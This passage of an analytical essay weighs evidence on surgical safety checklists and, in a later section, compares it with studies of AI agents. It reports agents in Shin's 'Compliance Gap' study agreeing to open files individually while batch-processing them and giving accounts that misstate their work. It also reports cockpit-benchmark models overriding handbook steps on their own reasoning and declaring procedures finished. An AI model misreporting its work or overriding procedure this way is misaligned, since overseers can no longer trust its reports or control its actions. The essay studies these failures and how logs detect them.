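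Poor fidelity, meaning that teams recorded the checklist as done without doing it, is a better explanation, and the earlier figures can be used to test it roughly. Suppose that a properly completed checklist prevents 47% of deaths and 36% of complications, as in the eight hospitals, and that Ontario's teams completed it in only 39% of operations, the figure Urbach and colleagues cite for a Dutch hospital. Deaths in Ontario would then have fallen by about 18% and complications by about 14%. The confidence interval for deaths just includes an 18% fall, but the interval for complications extends only to a 10% fall. The study estimated that complications fell by 3%, which would mean that fewer than one team in ten used the checklist properly and that Leape's remark was close to literally true. Miscoded complications could account for part of the gap, so poor fidelity may well be part of the explanation,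 but it's unlikely to be all of it.

About 61% of the operations were day cases, and a fifth were on the eye. The critics writing for Longwoods worried that so many minor operations would hide a benefit to high-risk patients, but Urbach and colleagues had analysed high-risk groups separately. Death rates fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients admitted to hospital and from 4.51% to 4.12% in emergency operations. These relative falls of 8 or 9% were similar to the fall in the whole group, and neither was statistically significant. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and might have been keener on it, did no better than those that waited for the deadline.

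The same critics argued that the Ontario figures show a benefit. The P value for the fall in deaths was 0.07 in one of the analyses, which they took to mean 93% confidence that about 70 people had died because teams did not use the checklist. This misreads the P value, which means that if nothing had really changed, chance would still produce a difference this large about seven times in a hundred. It doesn't give the probability that the checklist saved anyone, and it doesn't show what caused the difference. The critics are right, though, that a result short of significance is not proof of no effect. If the checklist, which takes two minutes per operation, did prevent 9% of deaths, that would be about 65 lives in three months in Ontario.

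The critics held up Scotland as an example of how to introduce the checklist properly. Hospitals there began using it in 2008, each with a local champion and continuing support. Surgical death rates had been flat for three years, and then fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a year. Ontario's death rate also fell by 0.06 points, between two periods nine months apart. Neither place had a control group, so the critics were treating much the same change as a success in Scotland and a failure of method in Ontario. They also cite a Scottish count of more than 9,000 lives saved. Even if the death rate had dropped by the full 0.18 points at the outset, saving that many people would have taken five million operations, roughly one for every person in Scotland, so the count must include lives saved in other ways.

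A head of surgery told Taylor that his hospitals had operated on the wrong side four times in the year before the checklist and never in the year after. When he asked whether he should report this, he was advised to carry on and consider publishing if the number was still zero. The anecdote unintentionally illustrates publication bias. A department whose errors had increased would hardly receive the same encouragement, so the published record fills up with successes. The Ontario result does not depend on who chose to publish, because the study included nearly every hospital in the province.

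In their reply in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) pointed out that they had used the same kind of comparison as the studies that found large benefits. Almost nobody had suggested that the checklist might work less well than those studies implied. Urbach and colleagues gave two reasons to think so. First, halving surgical deaths was more than the checklist's items could achieve together, and more than earlier research suggested even perfect care could achieve. Second, North American hospitals had required many of the items, such as marking the site of the operation, for years before the checklist, so there would have been few omissions left for it to prevent.

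### Random order in Norway, random patients in India

When Urbach and colleagues published their study, they wrote that no randomised trial had yet shown a benefit from the surgical checklist. Such trials are hard to run because a surgeon who uses the checklist for one patient will carry some of its habits over to the next, even without the checklist. Where the checklist is already national policy, as in Britain, no hospitals are left to serve as a comparison.

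Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, drew numbers to randomise the order in which five surgical specialties began using the checklist. The trial took place at two Norwegian hospitals, one with 1,100 beds and the other with 300. After three months of normal practice, the first specialty started using the checklist, and another followed every three to four weeks. For most of the changeover, some specialties were using the checklist and others were not, so the researchers could separate its effect from any general improvement over the ten-month trial.

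Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%, but the lower figure covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. This can exaggerate the checklist's benefit, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies and with very sick patients. Urbach and colleagues describe this problem at the Dutch hospital. For patients who had no checklist after it was introduced, the odds of dying were 1.57 times those of patients in the earlier period. Neither group had a checklist, so its absence can't explain the difference, and the patients themselves must have differed.

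Haugen and colleagues also report the complication rate for everyone who had surgery after the changeover, which is a fairer comparison. It was 12.4% of 3,083 operations, still far below the 19.9% before. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, criticises the trial for excluding operations without a full checklist, but including them makes little difference. Together, the overall rate and the rate with a full checklist imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations where teams used only part of the checklist or none, which is also lower than before the changeover. Partial use of the checklist may have helped, or other things in these hospitals may have been improving as well.

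The review also criticises the study because the two groups differed. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the first group and 55% of the second, while the shares of neurosurgery and general surgery fell. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, illness, urgency, anaesthetic and the date of the operation. The odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist, almost the same as before the adjustment, so the changing mix of patients probably doesn't explain the difference. A more serious weakness is that the draw set the order of only five departments. The researchers treated thousands of operations as independent, though operations in the same department share surgeons, routines and record-keeping, so the margin of error is likely to be too narrow.

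Surgeons and ward doctors recorded the complications as part of their normal work. They knew their department was using the checklist, but the researchers did not tell clinicians which outcomes the study measured. With the checklist, patients also went home after an average of 7.0 days instead of 7.8.

The trial offers good evidence on complications but very little on deaths. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. Nearly all of the change was at the smaller hospital, where the rate dropped from 1.9% to 0.2%, or roughly a dozen deaths before and one after. At the larger hospital the rate was 1.4% before and 1.3% after.

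Chaudhary, Varma and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist and Postoperative Outcomes*, individually randomised 700 surgical patients at a large Indian hospital into two equal groups and used a modified WHO checklist for one group. Patients in the checklist group had an average of 0.80 complications, compared with 0.97 in the other group. They also had fewer serious complications (0.23 per patient, compared with 0.33), and significantly fewer of them died.

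The staff knew which group each patient was in, although the patients did not. The trial would have understated the benefit if surgeons carried habits from one group over to the other, and overstated it if the people recording complications hoped for a particular answer. According to the 2016 review, the total complication rate, the length of stay and the rate of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did not change. The improvements were in wound problems, abdominal complications and bleeding. With so many outcomes compared in 700 patients, a few may differ by chance, and the evidence for fewer deaths was not strong (P = 0.04). The trial supports the Norwegian result on complications but adds little certainty about survival.

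### Pooled results and recent reviews

Combining studies makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't correct a weakness that the studies share. Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies in which the risk of death after the checklist was 0.57 times the earlier risk (interval 0.42 to 0.76), and the risk of complications was 0.63 times the earlier risk (interval 0.58 to 0.67). These intervals allow for chance, but not for the possibility that results were improving anyway at all the hospitals involved, or that hospitals with disappointing results never published them. In the Ontario study, which covered over 200,000 operations, both ratios were well above the corresponding intervals.

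The 2016 review did not find a consistent benefit. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, complications fell in settings with few resources, but the checklist did not appear effective in developed countries. The summary also describes several studies that found fewer deaths without fewer complications. This is odd, because a checklist should normally prevent deaths by preventing the complications that lead to them. Teams might have become better at rescuing patients after complications, but it's at least as likely that some of the falls in deaths had another cause. The difference between rich and poor countries is also less clear than the summary suggests, since complications fell significantly at the richer hospitals in the eight-hospital study and in Norway.

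More recent work is mostly of the same kind. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them randomised. The largest was the Ontario study. *Prevalence of adverse events in hip and knee arthroplasties* (2025), another before-and-after study, reports significantly fewer adverse events in joint replacements after two checklists came into use. It attributes this partly to staff adapting the checklists gradually and managers helping to build a culture of safety. Both may have contributed, but the study's design can't separate their effects from those of the checklists or from a general improvement over the same years.

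The older disputes are also hard to settle because few researchers have described how teams actually go through the checklist, a gap that *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, takes as its starting point. Most studies record whether a hospital had adopted the checklist or whether someone had marked it complete. When such a study finds no benefit, nobody can tell whether the checklist was ineffective or the team never really carried it out.

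### Why the results differ

The main studies made different comparisons and got different results. They also defined complications differently, so the complication rates in the table are useful mainly for seeing the change within each study.

| Study | What it compared | Size | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Eight hospitals before and after | 7,688 patients | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
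| Neily and colleagues | Hospitals with and without team training | 182,409 operations | Down 18% with training | Improved, in the 2011 follow-up |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals before and after | 215,711 operations | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | Five departments starting in random order | 5,295 operations | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |
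| Chaudhary and colleagues | Patients assigned at random | 700 patients | Significantly lower | 0.97 to 0.80 per patient |

The results for deaths conflict less than one might expect from the argument over Ontario. Ontario's confidence interval includes falls of up to 20%, so its result is compatible with the 18% fall among veterans. The Norwegian trial was too small to show much about deaths either way. Only the halving in the eight hospitals is clearly inconsistent with Ontario, and a smaller effect would be more plausible given what the items on the checklist can do. The main conflict is over complications, which fell by more than a third in the eight hospitals and in Norway but hardly at all in Ontario.

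Baseline risk explains part of this. A checklist can only catch omissions that people are making, and before the checklist only 34% of patients at the eight hospitals received all six of the tracked safety steps. Ontario's wound infection rate was 0.6%, a tenth of the rate at those hospitals, although the difference also reflects easier operations and less thorough counting. The clearest case is the poorer hospital that began giving antibiotics on time, where the checklist removed a common omission and patients benefited. But complications fell by a similar proportion in Norway, a rich country with a well-funded health service, so baseline risk can't be the whole explanation unless Norwegian teams were missing more steps than anyone recorded.

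Training fits the pattern too, though less neatly than the critics suggest. The veterans' programme was largely a course in teamwork, and in Norway every department had standard lectures and materials. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also reported a special intervention or educational programme when they introduced the checklist. Ontario had no requirement for formal team training and no standard way of introducing the checklist. If training made the difference, its quality must have mattered more than whether it happened. In a companion study, Haugen and colleagues looked for the change in attitudes that training is supposed to produce. They found no improvement in the safety culture of the operating rooms, although staff said they could handle complex situations better when they used the checklist.

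The time since the checklist was introduced explains the least about why the studies' results differ. The largest effect appeared in the study that started measuring soonest, and the Norwegian departments had the checklist for only months.

It is harder to judge how faithfully hospitals used the checklist, because the studies measured this differently. In Norway, nurses recorded checklist use during each operation and found full use in 73% of operations. Ontario's hospitals reported 92% compliance in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% afterwards. Ontario's scheme was compulsory but not audited, whereas staff on the Norwegian research project were checking compliance, so Ontario's higher figures probably reflect staff ticking boxes without fully using the checklist. As the calculation above suggests, though, this would have to be almost universal to hide an effect on complications as large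 as the one in the eight hospitals.

The larger effects may also be partly due to how the studies were done. In the eight-hospital, Norwegian and Indian studies, the researchers who measured the results had also helped introduce the checklist. The Ontario researchers had no part in introducing it and relied on routine records. People who run a project are likely to make sure staff carry it out well, which would produce a real benefit. They may also be more inclined to see improvement, or to choose hospitals where it is likely. Both the real benefit and these biases would make the measured effect larger where researchers are more involved, and none of these studies can separate them.

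The checklist probably prevents complications where teams often miss routine steps and somebody makes sure they actually use it. Where the steps are already routine, or the checklist is mostly paperwork, any reduction in deaths is probably modest and could be zero. Almost every improvement that researchers could trace to a particular item came from correcting an omission, above all a late or missing antibiotic. None of these studies counted how often teams using the checklist discovered that the surgeon had made the wrong diagnosis or planned the wrong operation, so they offer very little evidence about whether it catches misjudgements.

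## Whether the steps are really carried out, by surgical teams and by AI agents

Most of the hospital studies relied on records of checklist use, which show that someone ticked a box but not whether the team carried out the step. Measuring that requires someone to watch the team. The same question arises with AI agents, but software can log every action they take.

### Spoken items and ticked items

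In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues compared checklist records with video and sound recordings from a gynaecological operating room in Copenhagen. The recordings covered 45 operations in 2021, all but one planned. The department's version of the checklist had 28 items, and a nurse ticked them off on a computer screen. The researchers counted an item as done only if someone in the room said it aloud at the right time.

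| Phase | Items | Said aloud on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 15 | 40% | 80% |
| Time-out | 8 | 47% | 95% |
| Sign out | 5 | 57% | 92% |
| Whole checklist | 28 | 47% | 89% |

On average, a team covered about 13 items aloud and the nurse ticked about 25. No team covered more than six of the eight time-out items, yet the record showed all eight as complete in at least 31 of the 45 operations. Teams skipped the sign-out in nine operations, but it was missing from the record in only three. The video figure of 57% for sign-out covers only the operations that included a sign-out.

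The researchers also found that, on average, 76% of people stopped what they were doing to take part, while the rest were opening instruments, putting on gloves, using a phone or talking. A typical time-out lasted about 40 seconds. Teams were most consistent about confirming the patient's identity and the procedure, and they gathered around the patient to do it. They rarely went through the sign-in as a sequence, instead raising its items piecemeal while people prepared equipment and walked in and out. When someone joined the team partway through an operation, nobody repeated any checks.

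The 47% probably understates how many of the underlying steps staff took, because several sign-in items, such as testing the anaesthetic machine, can be done without being announced. But items such as the surgeon's warning about a difficult step are meant to pass information between people, so silence means the check failed. The study was small and covered one room. Everyone knew about the cameras, so ordinary practice may be worse. Teodor Grantcharov, whose group introduced the recording system, co-wrote the study and has some interest in showing that video reveals what records miss.

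In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained observers watched 854 operations at ten hospitals. Colorado's hospitals had described the checklist as standard practice, but the observers found that compliance fell short and differed between specialties. Most of the operating-room staff interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently. Several said that people marked it complete when it wasn't.

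Audits differ on which parts of the checklist are followed least well. At a Sudanese hospital, *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* found team introductions recorded in only 22 of 101 operations. *Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, from another hospital, found better compliance at sign-in than in the two later phases, and suggests this is because sign-in mostly involves documents while the others require people to talk. In Copenhagen, compliance was worst at sign-in. These results may differ because of how compliance was measured, since an auditor who accepts a signed form as evidence will rate the phase with the most forms highly.

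In the simple model of omissions described earlier, a surgical check removes 80% of omissions if fidelity is 0.89, as the Danish records imply, but only 42% if it is 0.47, as the video implies. The gap between the records and the video also makes Leape's complaint about Ontario's unaudited figures easier to believe, because none of the 45 Danish teams went through the whole list aloud.

Surgeons also skip checks meant to catch misjudgements. In keyhole gallbladder removal, the surgeon must cut the cystic duct but not the common bile duct. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries in which 97% came mainly from mistaking one duct for the other and 3% from poor technique. Surgical societies therefore recommend a step called the critical view of safety, in which the surgeon exposes the anatomy until there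 is no doubt about which duct is which. Video audits found that surgeons achieved it correctly in 9% to 16% of operations. A surgeon who already feels sure which duct is which presumably sees little reason to prove it, so this check is most likely to miss confident errors.

### Complete checklists and healthier patients

Patients whose teams completed the checklist often do better than patients whose teams didn't, as we would expect if the checklist works less well when it is poorly carried out. But this is much weaker evidence than it looks, because teams tend to skip the checklist for the patients most at risk, as at the Dutch hospital mentioned earlier.

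Suppose a hospital performs 8,000 planned operations, after which 0.5% of patients die, and 2,000 emergency operations, after which 5% die. Teams complete the checklist in half of the planned operations and a tenth of the emergencies, and the checklist has no effect.

| Checklist | Planned operations | Emergencies | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4,000 | 200 | 30 | 0.7% |
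| Incomplete or absent | 4,000 | 1,800 | 110 | 1.9% |

In this example, a complete checklist appears to cut deaths by more than 60%. Researchers can adjust for urgency and recorded illness, which would remove this effect, but they can't adjust for things nobody wrote down, such as a surgeon's sense that the patient was about to deteriorate. A complication can also cause an incomplete checklist, because the sign-out comes at the end and a team rushing a bleeding patient to intensive care may skip it. Teams that complete checklists may also be better organised in other ways.

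In the Danish video study, eight of the 45 patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Their teams had covered 43% of sign-in items, 45% of time-out items and 49% of sign-out items. The first two figures were close to the averages for all 45 patients, but the sign-out figure was not. Eight patients are far too few to show whether covering more of the checklist improves outcomes. A convincing study would randomly assign some teams to an intervention that raises completion, such as video feedback, and compare outcomes for all of their patients with those of the other teams.

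### Agents that agree to a procedure and then take a shortcut

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared AI agents' accounts of their procedure with their logs over 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. The procedure was to open each file individually, but the models also had a tool that processed the whole batch in one call. Shin measured the share of files opened individually under four wordings of the request.

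| Wording | Average of six models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Default ("check these files") | 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Speaking as a senior auditor | 61% | 10%, 100% |
| Deadline tomorrow | 75% | 30%, 100% |
| "Do NOT batch read" | 66% | 0%, 100% |

Under the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but used the batch tool every time. In a separate experiment with three models, Shin removed the batch tool, and overall compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. Two of the models reached 100%, which is unsurprising because only one way of reading the files remained. The third, Llama 3.3, reached only 24%, so it left most of the files unopened, a clearer failure than using a shortcut.

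Compliance also depended on the task. Models complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision, as in an audit trail, but only 4% of the time when told to find and mask personal data before analysing a file. Shin attributes this to developers training models on people's ratings of their text. A written reason improves the text, whereas masking data first or opening files one at a time does not change it. This explanation fits the results, but Shin did not vary the training in a way that would properly test it. The Danish nurses, who have had no such training, also recorded more work than they had done.

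An agent that uses a batch tool may be trying to work efficiently, not to deceive. If the tool returns everything that a file-by-file reading would, the client loses only an accurate account of how the agent did the work. It's also unclear how explicit the default request was. Shin opens with an auditor who forbids scripts, but gives the default wording only as "check these files". An agent that received only those words would break no instruction by using a batch tool. Oddly, a deadline also raised compliance more than an outright ban on batch reading did, which suggests that the agents were reacting to details of wording as much as weighing up whether to obey.

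Two results count against the efficiency defence. Agents used the batch tool about equally often whether it was honest or deceptive, so its reliability did not explain their choice, though they may have been unable to tell whether it was reliable. The masking task also had no batch tool, and an agent that analyses personal data before masking it defeats the purpose of the instruction, however good its final report. Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to make a trial purchase with each payment method, and it only runs a script to check that the pages load. That shortcut would matter to her because a page can load and still reject a card. Shin planted errors in the files, which could have shown whether shortcuts made agents miss more of them, but the main results are only compliance rates.

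The study has one author, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Shin also calls the gap "structurally inevitable", which goes beyond the evidence. The supporting theorem shows that if training rewards only text, agents with the same reward can behave differently. Concluding that they will choose the shortcut requires a further assumption, and the theorem does not cover training that rewards actions. In practice the gap was easy to close, because a single reminder during the session restored full compliance in all 30 sessions.

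### Whether text can reveal a skipped procedure

Shin makes a second claim, that nobody can detect the gap from an agent's text alone, whether the reader is a person or a model. If true, asking an agent for a fuller account of its work would be useless. The argument starts by splitting behaviour into the part that the text predicts and a remainder:

D = B − E[B | Y]

Here B is what the agent did, Y is its text, and E[B | Y] is the best guess about B from reading Y. Shin then assumes that D is statistically independent of Y and concludes that readers can't learn anything about D from Y.

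That conclusion is correct but adds almost nothing to the assumption. Let B be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that agents whose reports mention a batch tool complied 10% of the time and the others 70% of the time. Then D is either 0.9 or −0.1 for the first group, and either 0.3 or −0.7 for the second. The possible values of D depend on the text, so the assumption fails. Because B has only two values, the assumption can hold only if the text carries no information about compliance or determines it completely. The theorem therefore can't show that text is uninformative in cases where that is in doubt.

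The experiment is more useful than the theorem. Nine people without special expertise read the text from 29 sessions and classified each as genuine, partial or false compliance. They barely agreed with each other (0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Guessing should have identified a few of those, so the readers may have leaned towards suspicion. Six AI models given the same texts were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best, where chance would give about 33%. Shin describes these figures as preliminary. If they hold up, the text carries some information, but far less than the log, from which a simple program classified at least 95% of sessions correctly. Although the theorem is weak, anyone who needs to know whether an agent followed a procedure should still read its log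 instead of its report.

### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

Newer models also leave procedures unfinished. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as copilots in a simulated cockpit. The tasks were 73 emergencies in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44-180, and each model attempted each task three times. The model read instruments and set switches while a notional human captain flew the plane. To succeed, it had to reach every final setting in the manufacturer's handbook without breaking a safety rule. Its instructions were to finish every applicable step, with a warning that normal readings did not mean the procedure was complete.

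Success rates ranged from 12.3% for Qwen3.5-122B to 72.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in all three attempts on 53% of the tasks. The 12 models failed 1,604 times in total. In two-thirds of these failures, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting an engine, but left other steps undone. In about a third, it missed a critical goal. Only 20 attempts completed the procedure but broke a safety rule.

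Many of the missed steps look like oversights. When a model left out a step, Yuan and colleagues checked whether it had taken that step in another attempt at the same task. Ten of the 12 models had done so in more than half of these cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol had in 88%. This makes it less likely that the models simply didn't know the steps, though a model that was unsure whether a step applied might also take it on only some attempts.

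The researchers then read all 557 failed attempts by four models whose reasoning they could see. In 54.4% of them, the model dropped or undid a step without giving a reason, and in 39.1% it acted against the handbook for a reason it gave. The researchers also counted each unmet goal or broken safety rule separately, and the two kinds of failure changed very differently as models improved.

| Model | Success rate | Failed items with no stated reason | Failed items with a stated reason |
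|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 526 | 164 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 241 | 157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 109 | 152 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 114 | 117 |

The better models skipped far fewer steps without explanation, but they departed from the procedure for a stated reason almost as often as the weakest. Four models are a small sample, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its action. Still, the pattern suggests that unexplained omissions will become less common as models improve, while reasoned departures will need another remedy.

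In one attempt, DeepSeek departed from the handbook's procedure for an electrical fire in a Cessna, which requires the crew to switch off the standby battery. DeepSeek reasoned that the battery should probably stay armed, as in normal operation, and left it on, so the fire kept burning. It read the warning panel five times. Each reading showed an electrical fire, but DeepSeek decided that the light might just stay on until someone reset the system. It then opened the cabin vents, restored the power and declared the procedure finished. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on any electrical-fire task.

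Different models also gave the same wrong reasons. In a Piper engine fire, three of the four models closed a cooling flap on the burning engine to starve the fire of air, which is sensible in general but wrong for this aircraft, whose handbook says to open the flap. At least three models shared a reason of this kind in four types of emergency. On the 20 tasks from those four types, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 80% on a comparison set that weaker models had found equally hard. A second model asked to review the first might well approve the closed flap, for the same reason that a second doctor can repeat the first doctor's mistake.

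These models worked from memory, without a handbook or checklist, so the results show how well they recall and finish a procedure but not how well they follow a written one. A checklist that included the standby battery might have prevented DeepSeek's error, if DeepSeek had followed it over its own reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also had no human pilots for comparison.

### Logs and understanding

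Observing surgical teams takes a lot of work. The Danish study needed consent from everyone in the room and researchers to review the footage of each operation, and it covered only 45 operations. An agent's tool calls are logged as it works, so a program can check every session, and a developer who checks the log doesn't have to rely on the agent to tick off its own steps accurately. The scaffold can also block the agent from continuing until a step appears in the log. Skipped steps are therefore easier to detect and prevent with agents than with surgical teams.

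The advantage is smaller for misjudgements. According to its log, DeepSeek checked the warning panel repeatedly before restoring the power, but explained away what it saw. A scaffold that required the check would not have stopped it. Likewise, an agent made to open 50 files one at a time can open them all and use none. Møller and colleagues could at least count how many people in the room had stopped to listen, although someone who has stopped may not be paying attention. Agents give no such sign. A developer could ask for a written explanation of what each step showed, but this may add little, because DeepSeek had a reason for leaving the battery on, and models in Shin's experiment already gave written reasons 97% of the time.

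## Experiments with checklists for diagnosis

A surgical team can complete every item on its checklist and still treat the wrong disease. Several research groups have tested whether checklists that doctors use while making a diagnosis can catch this error. Most used written cases, heart tracings or simulated patients, and many of the participants were students or trainees.

### Lists read aloud to real patients

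Ely and Graber, whose list of causes for shortness of breath appeared earlier, tested their checklists between 2010 and 2013. They randomly assigned 14 physicians at the University of Iowa either to use the checklists or to work as usual. The physicians saw 100 patients in total, in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. Those with checklists examined the patient, stated a diagnosis, and then read aloud a card for the patient's main symptom. The cards listed an average of 22 possible diagnoses. A month later, the researchers checked medical records and phoned patients to find out whether the first diagnosis had been right.

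Physicians with checklists misdiagnosed 11.2% of their patients on average, and physicians without them misdiagnosed 17.8%. There were only 17 errors, so the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.46), and Ely and Graber calculated that a proper test would need 230 patients in each group. The difference was larger among emergency physicians (19.1% against 45.0%), but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and it involved only five doctors, three in one group and two in the other. At least three of the emergency physicians' errors may not have been errors, because some emergency physicians write "abdominal pain" in the record instead of a diagnosis, perhaps for legal reasons.

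Reading the checklist took 80 seconds on average, and the number of diagnoses the physicians were considering rose from 4.3 to 6.5. But only one physician changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one. That physician had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, then considered a drug side effect after reading the list. The swelling went away after the patient stopped taking two medicines.

The published averages imply that about seven errors remained in the checklist group, so the checklists caught roughly one wrong diagnosis in eight. Correcting one diagnosis among 53 patients lowers the error rate by about two percentage points. The rest of the 6.6-point difference must have had another cause, such as chance or physicians thinking harder because they knew they would be given a checklist.

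No physician dropped a correct diagnosis after reading the list. But only about 45 of the first diagnoses were correct, and a group that small could show no cases even if the true rate of dropping correct diagnoses were 6%. In the model described earlier, a rate of 1% was enough for the list to do more harm than good in a clinic with few errors.

Trials on real patients are rare. In *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019) searched for studies of audit and communication methods that clinicians had used with real patients, and found 26 published up to April 2017. Sixteen of these tested technology such as computer alerts. One compared symptom-specific checklists with a general checklist in an emergency department and reported that the checklists helped by suggesting extra possibilities, but the study had a sample of 15 and was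 not randomized.

### Seventeen possible diagnoses, with and without the right one

A list of diagnoses can supply the right answer only if it includes that answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested how much this matters. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Each case opened with a 30-second video of an actor struggling to breathe. The student could then choose any of 30 tests, in any order, and read, view or listen to the results before typing in a diagnosis.

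The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of about 30. One group gave only a final diagnosis. Another received a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them before deciding. The third received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses. The list had two versions, each containing the right answer for three of the six cases, so every student in this group worked on some cases with the right answer listed and some without it. The researchers warned these students that the right answer might not be on the list.

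| Help given | Student wrote down the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt only | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt and list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The prompt alone made no significant difference. The list that included the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, or 23 after adjustment for case difficulty.

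The table also suggests how the printed list helped. In the prompt-only group, 69% of students' own lists included the right diagnosis but only 53% of final answers were right, so in about one case in six a student thought of the right disease and then chose another. When the printed list included the right diagnosis, the figures were 89% and 75%, a gap nearly as large. The printed list therefore helped students think of the right disease more often, by filling gaps in knowledge or recall, but did little to help them choose between the candidates.

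When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, accuracy was six points lower than with no help. This could be chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 15 points worse to 9 points better. Kämmer and colleagues still worry that an incomplete list may do harm, and they question the overall benefit of such lists because no list can include everything. But if accuracy is 75% with the right diagnosis on the list and 43% without it, as they found, a list beats no list as long as it contains the right diagnosis in more than about one case in five. Even if a missing diagnosis lowers accuracy by 15 points, the list would need to contain the right one only about 40% of the time. A sensible list of causes for a common symptom should contain it much more often. The patients whose diagnosis is missing will mostly be those with rare diseases, though, who are already the most likely to be misdiagnosed.

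The effect on confidence is more worrying, because both lists raised it by about 10 points after adjustment, including the one that did not improve accuracy. A student who has considered 17 possibilities and rejected 16 may feel thorough even if the correct diagnosis was not on the list. The list can then make the student confident in an error they would otherwise have doubted. Kämmer and colleagues found no significant change in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but six cases per student is too few to measure that well.

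Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, found no clear benefit from checklists among more experienced people. They gave ten written cases to 36 fourth-year trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar, and gave a randomly chosen half a list of possible diagnoses with each case. The trainees made an average of 3.5 errors in the ten cases. Those with lists did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.56). The trial had only 18 people in each group, so it could have missed a useful effect, and Khan and colleagues don't report whether every list contained the right diagnosis. In a separate comparison, fourth-year trainees made significantly fewer errors than first-year trainees on the same cases, so the effect of experience was large enough to detect in a small study.

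### Features and biases on heart tracings

Another type of content checklist names the features a doctor should look at. For an electrocardiogram, these are the heart's rate and rhythm, the overall direction of its electrical activity, signs of thickened muscle or poor blood supply, and the length of certain intervals. Doctors who read electrocardiograms already know these features, but the list can still help if they looked at the tracing too quickly.

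In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) tracked the eye movements of 16 cardiology trainees, who each read 12 difficult ECG tracings and then checked their readings. They used a checklist of features for half of the tracings and were told only to check silently for the other half. They initially made about 1.5 errors per tracing, and corrected an average of 0.27 of these with the checklist and 0.04 without it. With the checklist, they also spent 32 seconds checking instead of 21 and looked at 65% of the tracing's 12 panels instead of 55%. The study didn't fix the checking time, so the extra 11 seconds might explain the whole benefit. But the trainees also spent more of their checking time moving their eyes within a single panel when they used the checklist, which suggests closer inspection.

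These trainees were looking at the evidence again. Sibbald and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which clinicians examined a heart simulator. A checklist helped them find and fix up to 10% of their errors, but only if they could re-examine the simulator. Going through the same list from memory did not help, since doctors can't recall a feature they never noticed.

Other experiments with the same type of list had also produced positive results. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), 15 experts read 18 tracings under four sets of instructions, and they spotted more of their errors with the list than when simply asked to look again. *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014) reports that clinicians at every level used the list successfully and that novices benefited most.

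A larger experiment then compared the two kinds of checklist and found no benefit from either. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) recruited 61 trainee doctors in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, 40 in their first year after medical school and 21 near the end of their training. One group learned about five common biases and received a bias checklist, and another received the list of features. The control group received only a general instruction to review their work carefully. Everyone practised on six tracings and then read 20 more. They wrote down an interpretation of each tracing before checking it, and could then revise it.

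Errors after checking did not differ significantly between the three groups. Participants revised only 97 of 1,220 interpretations, and those 97 contained an average of 1.87 errors before revision and 1.86 after it.

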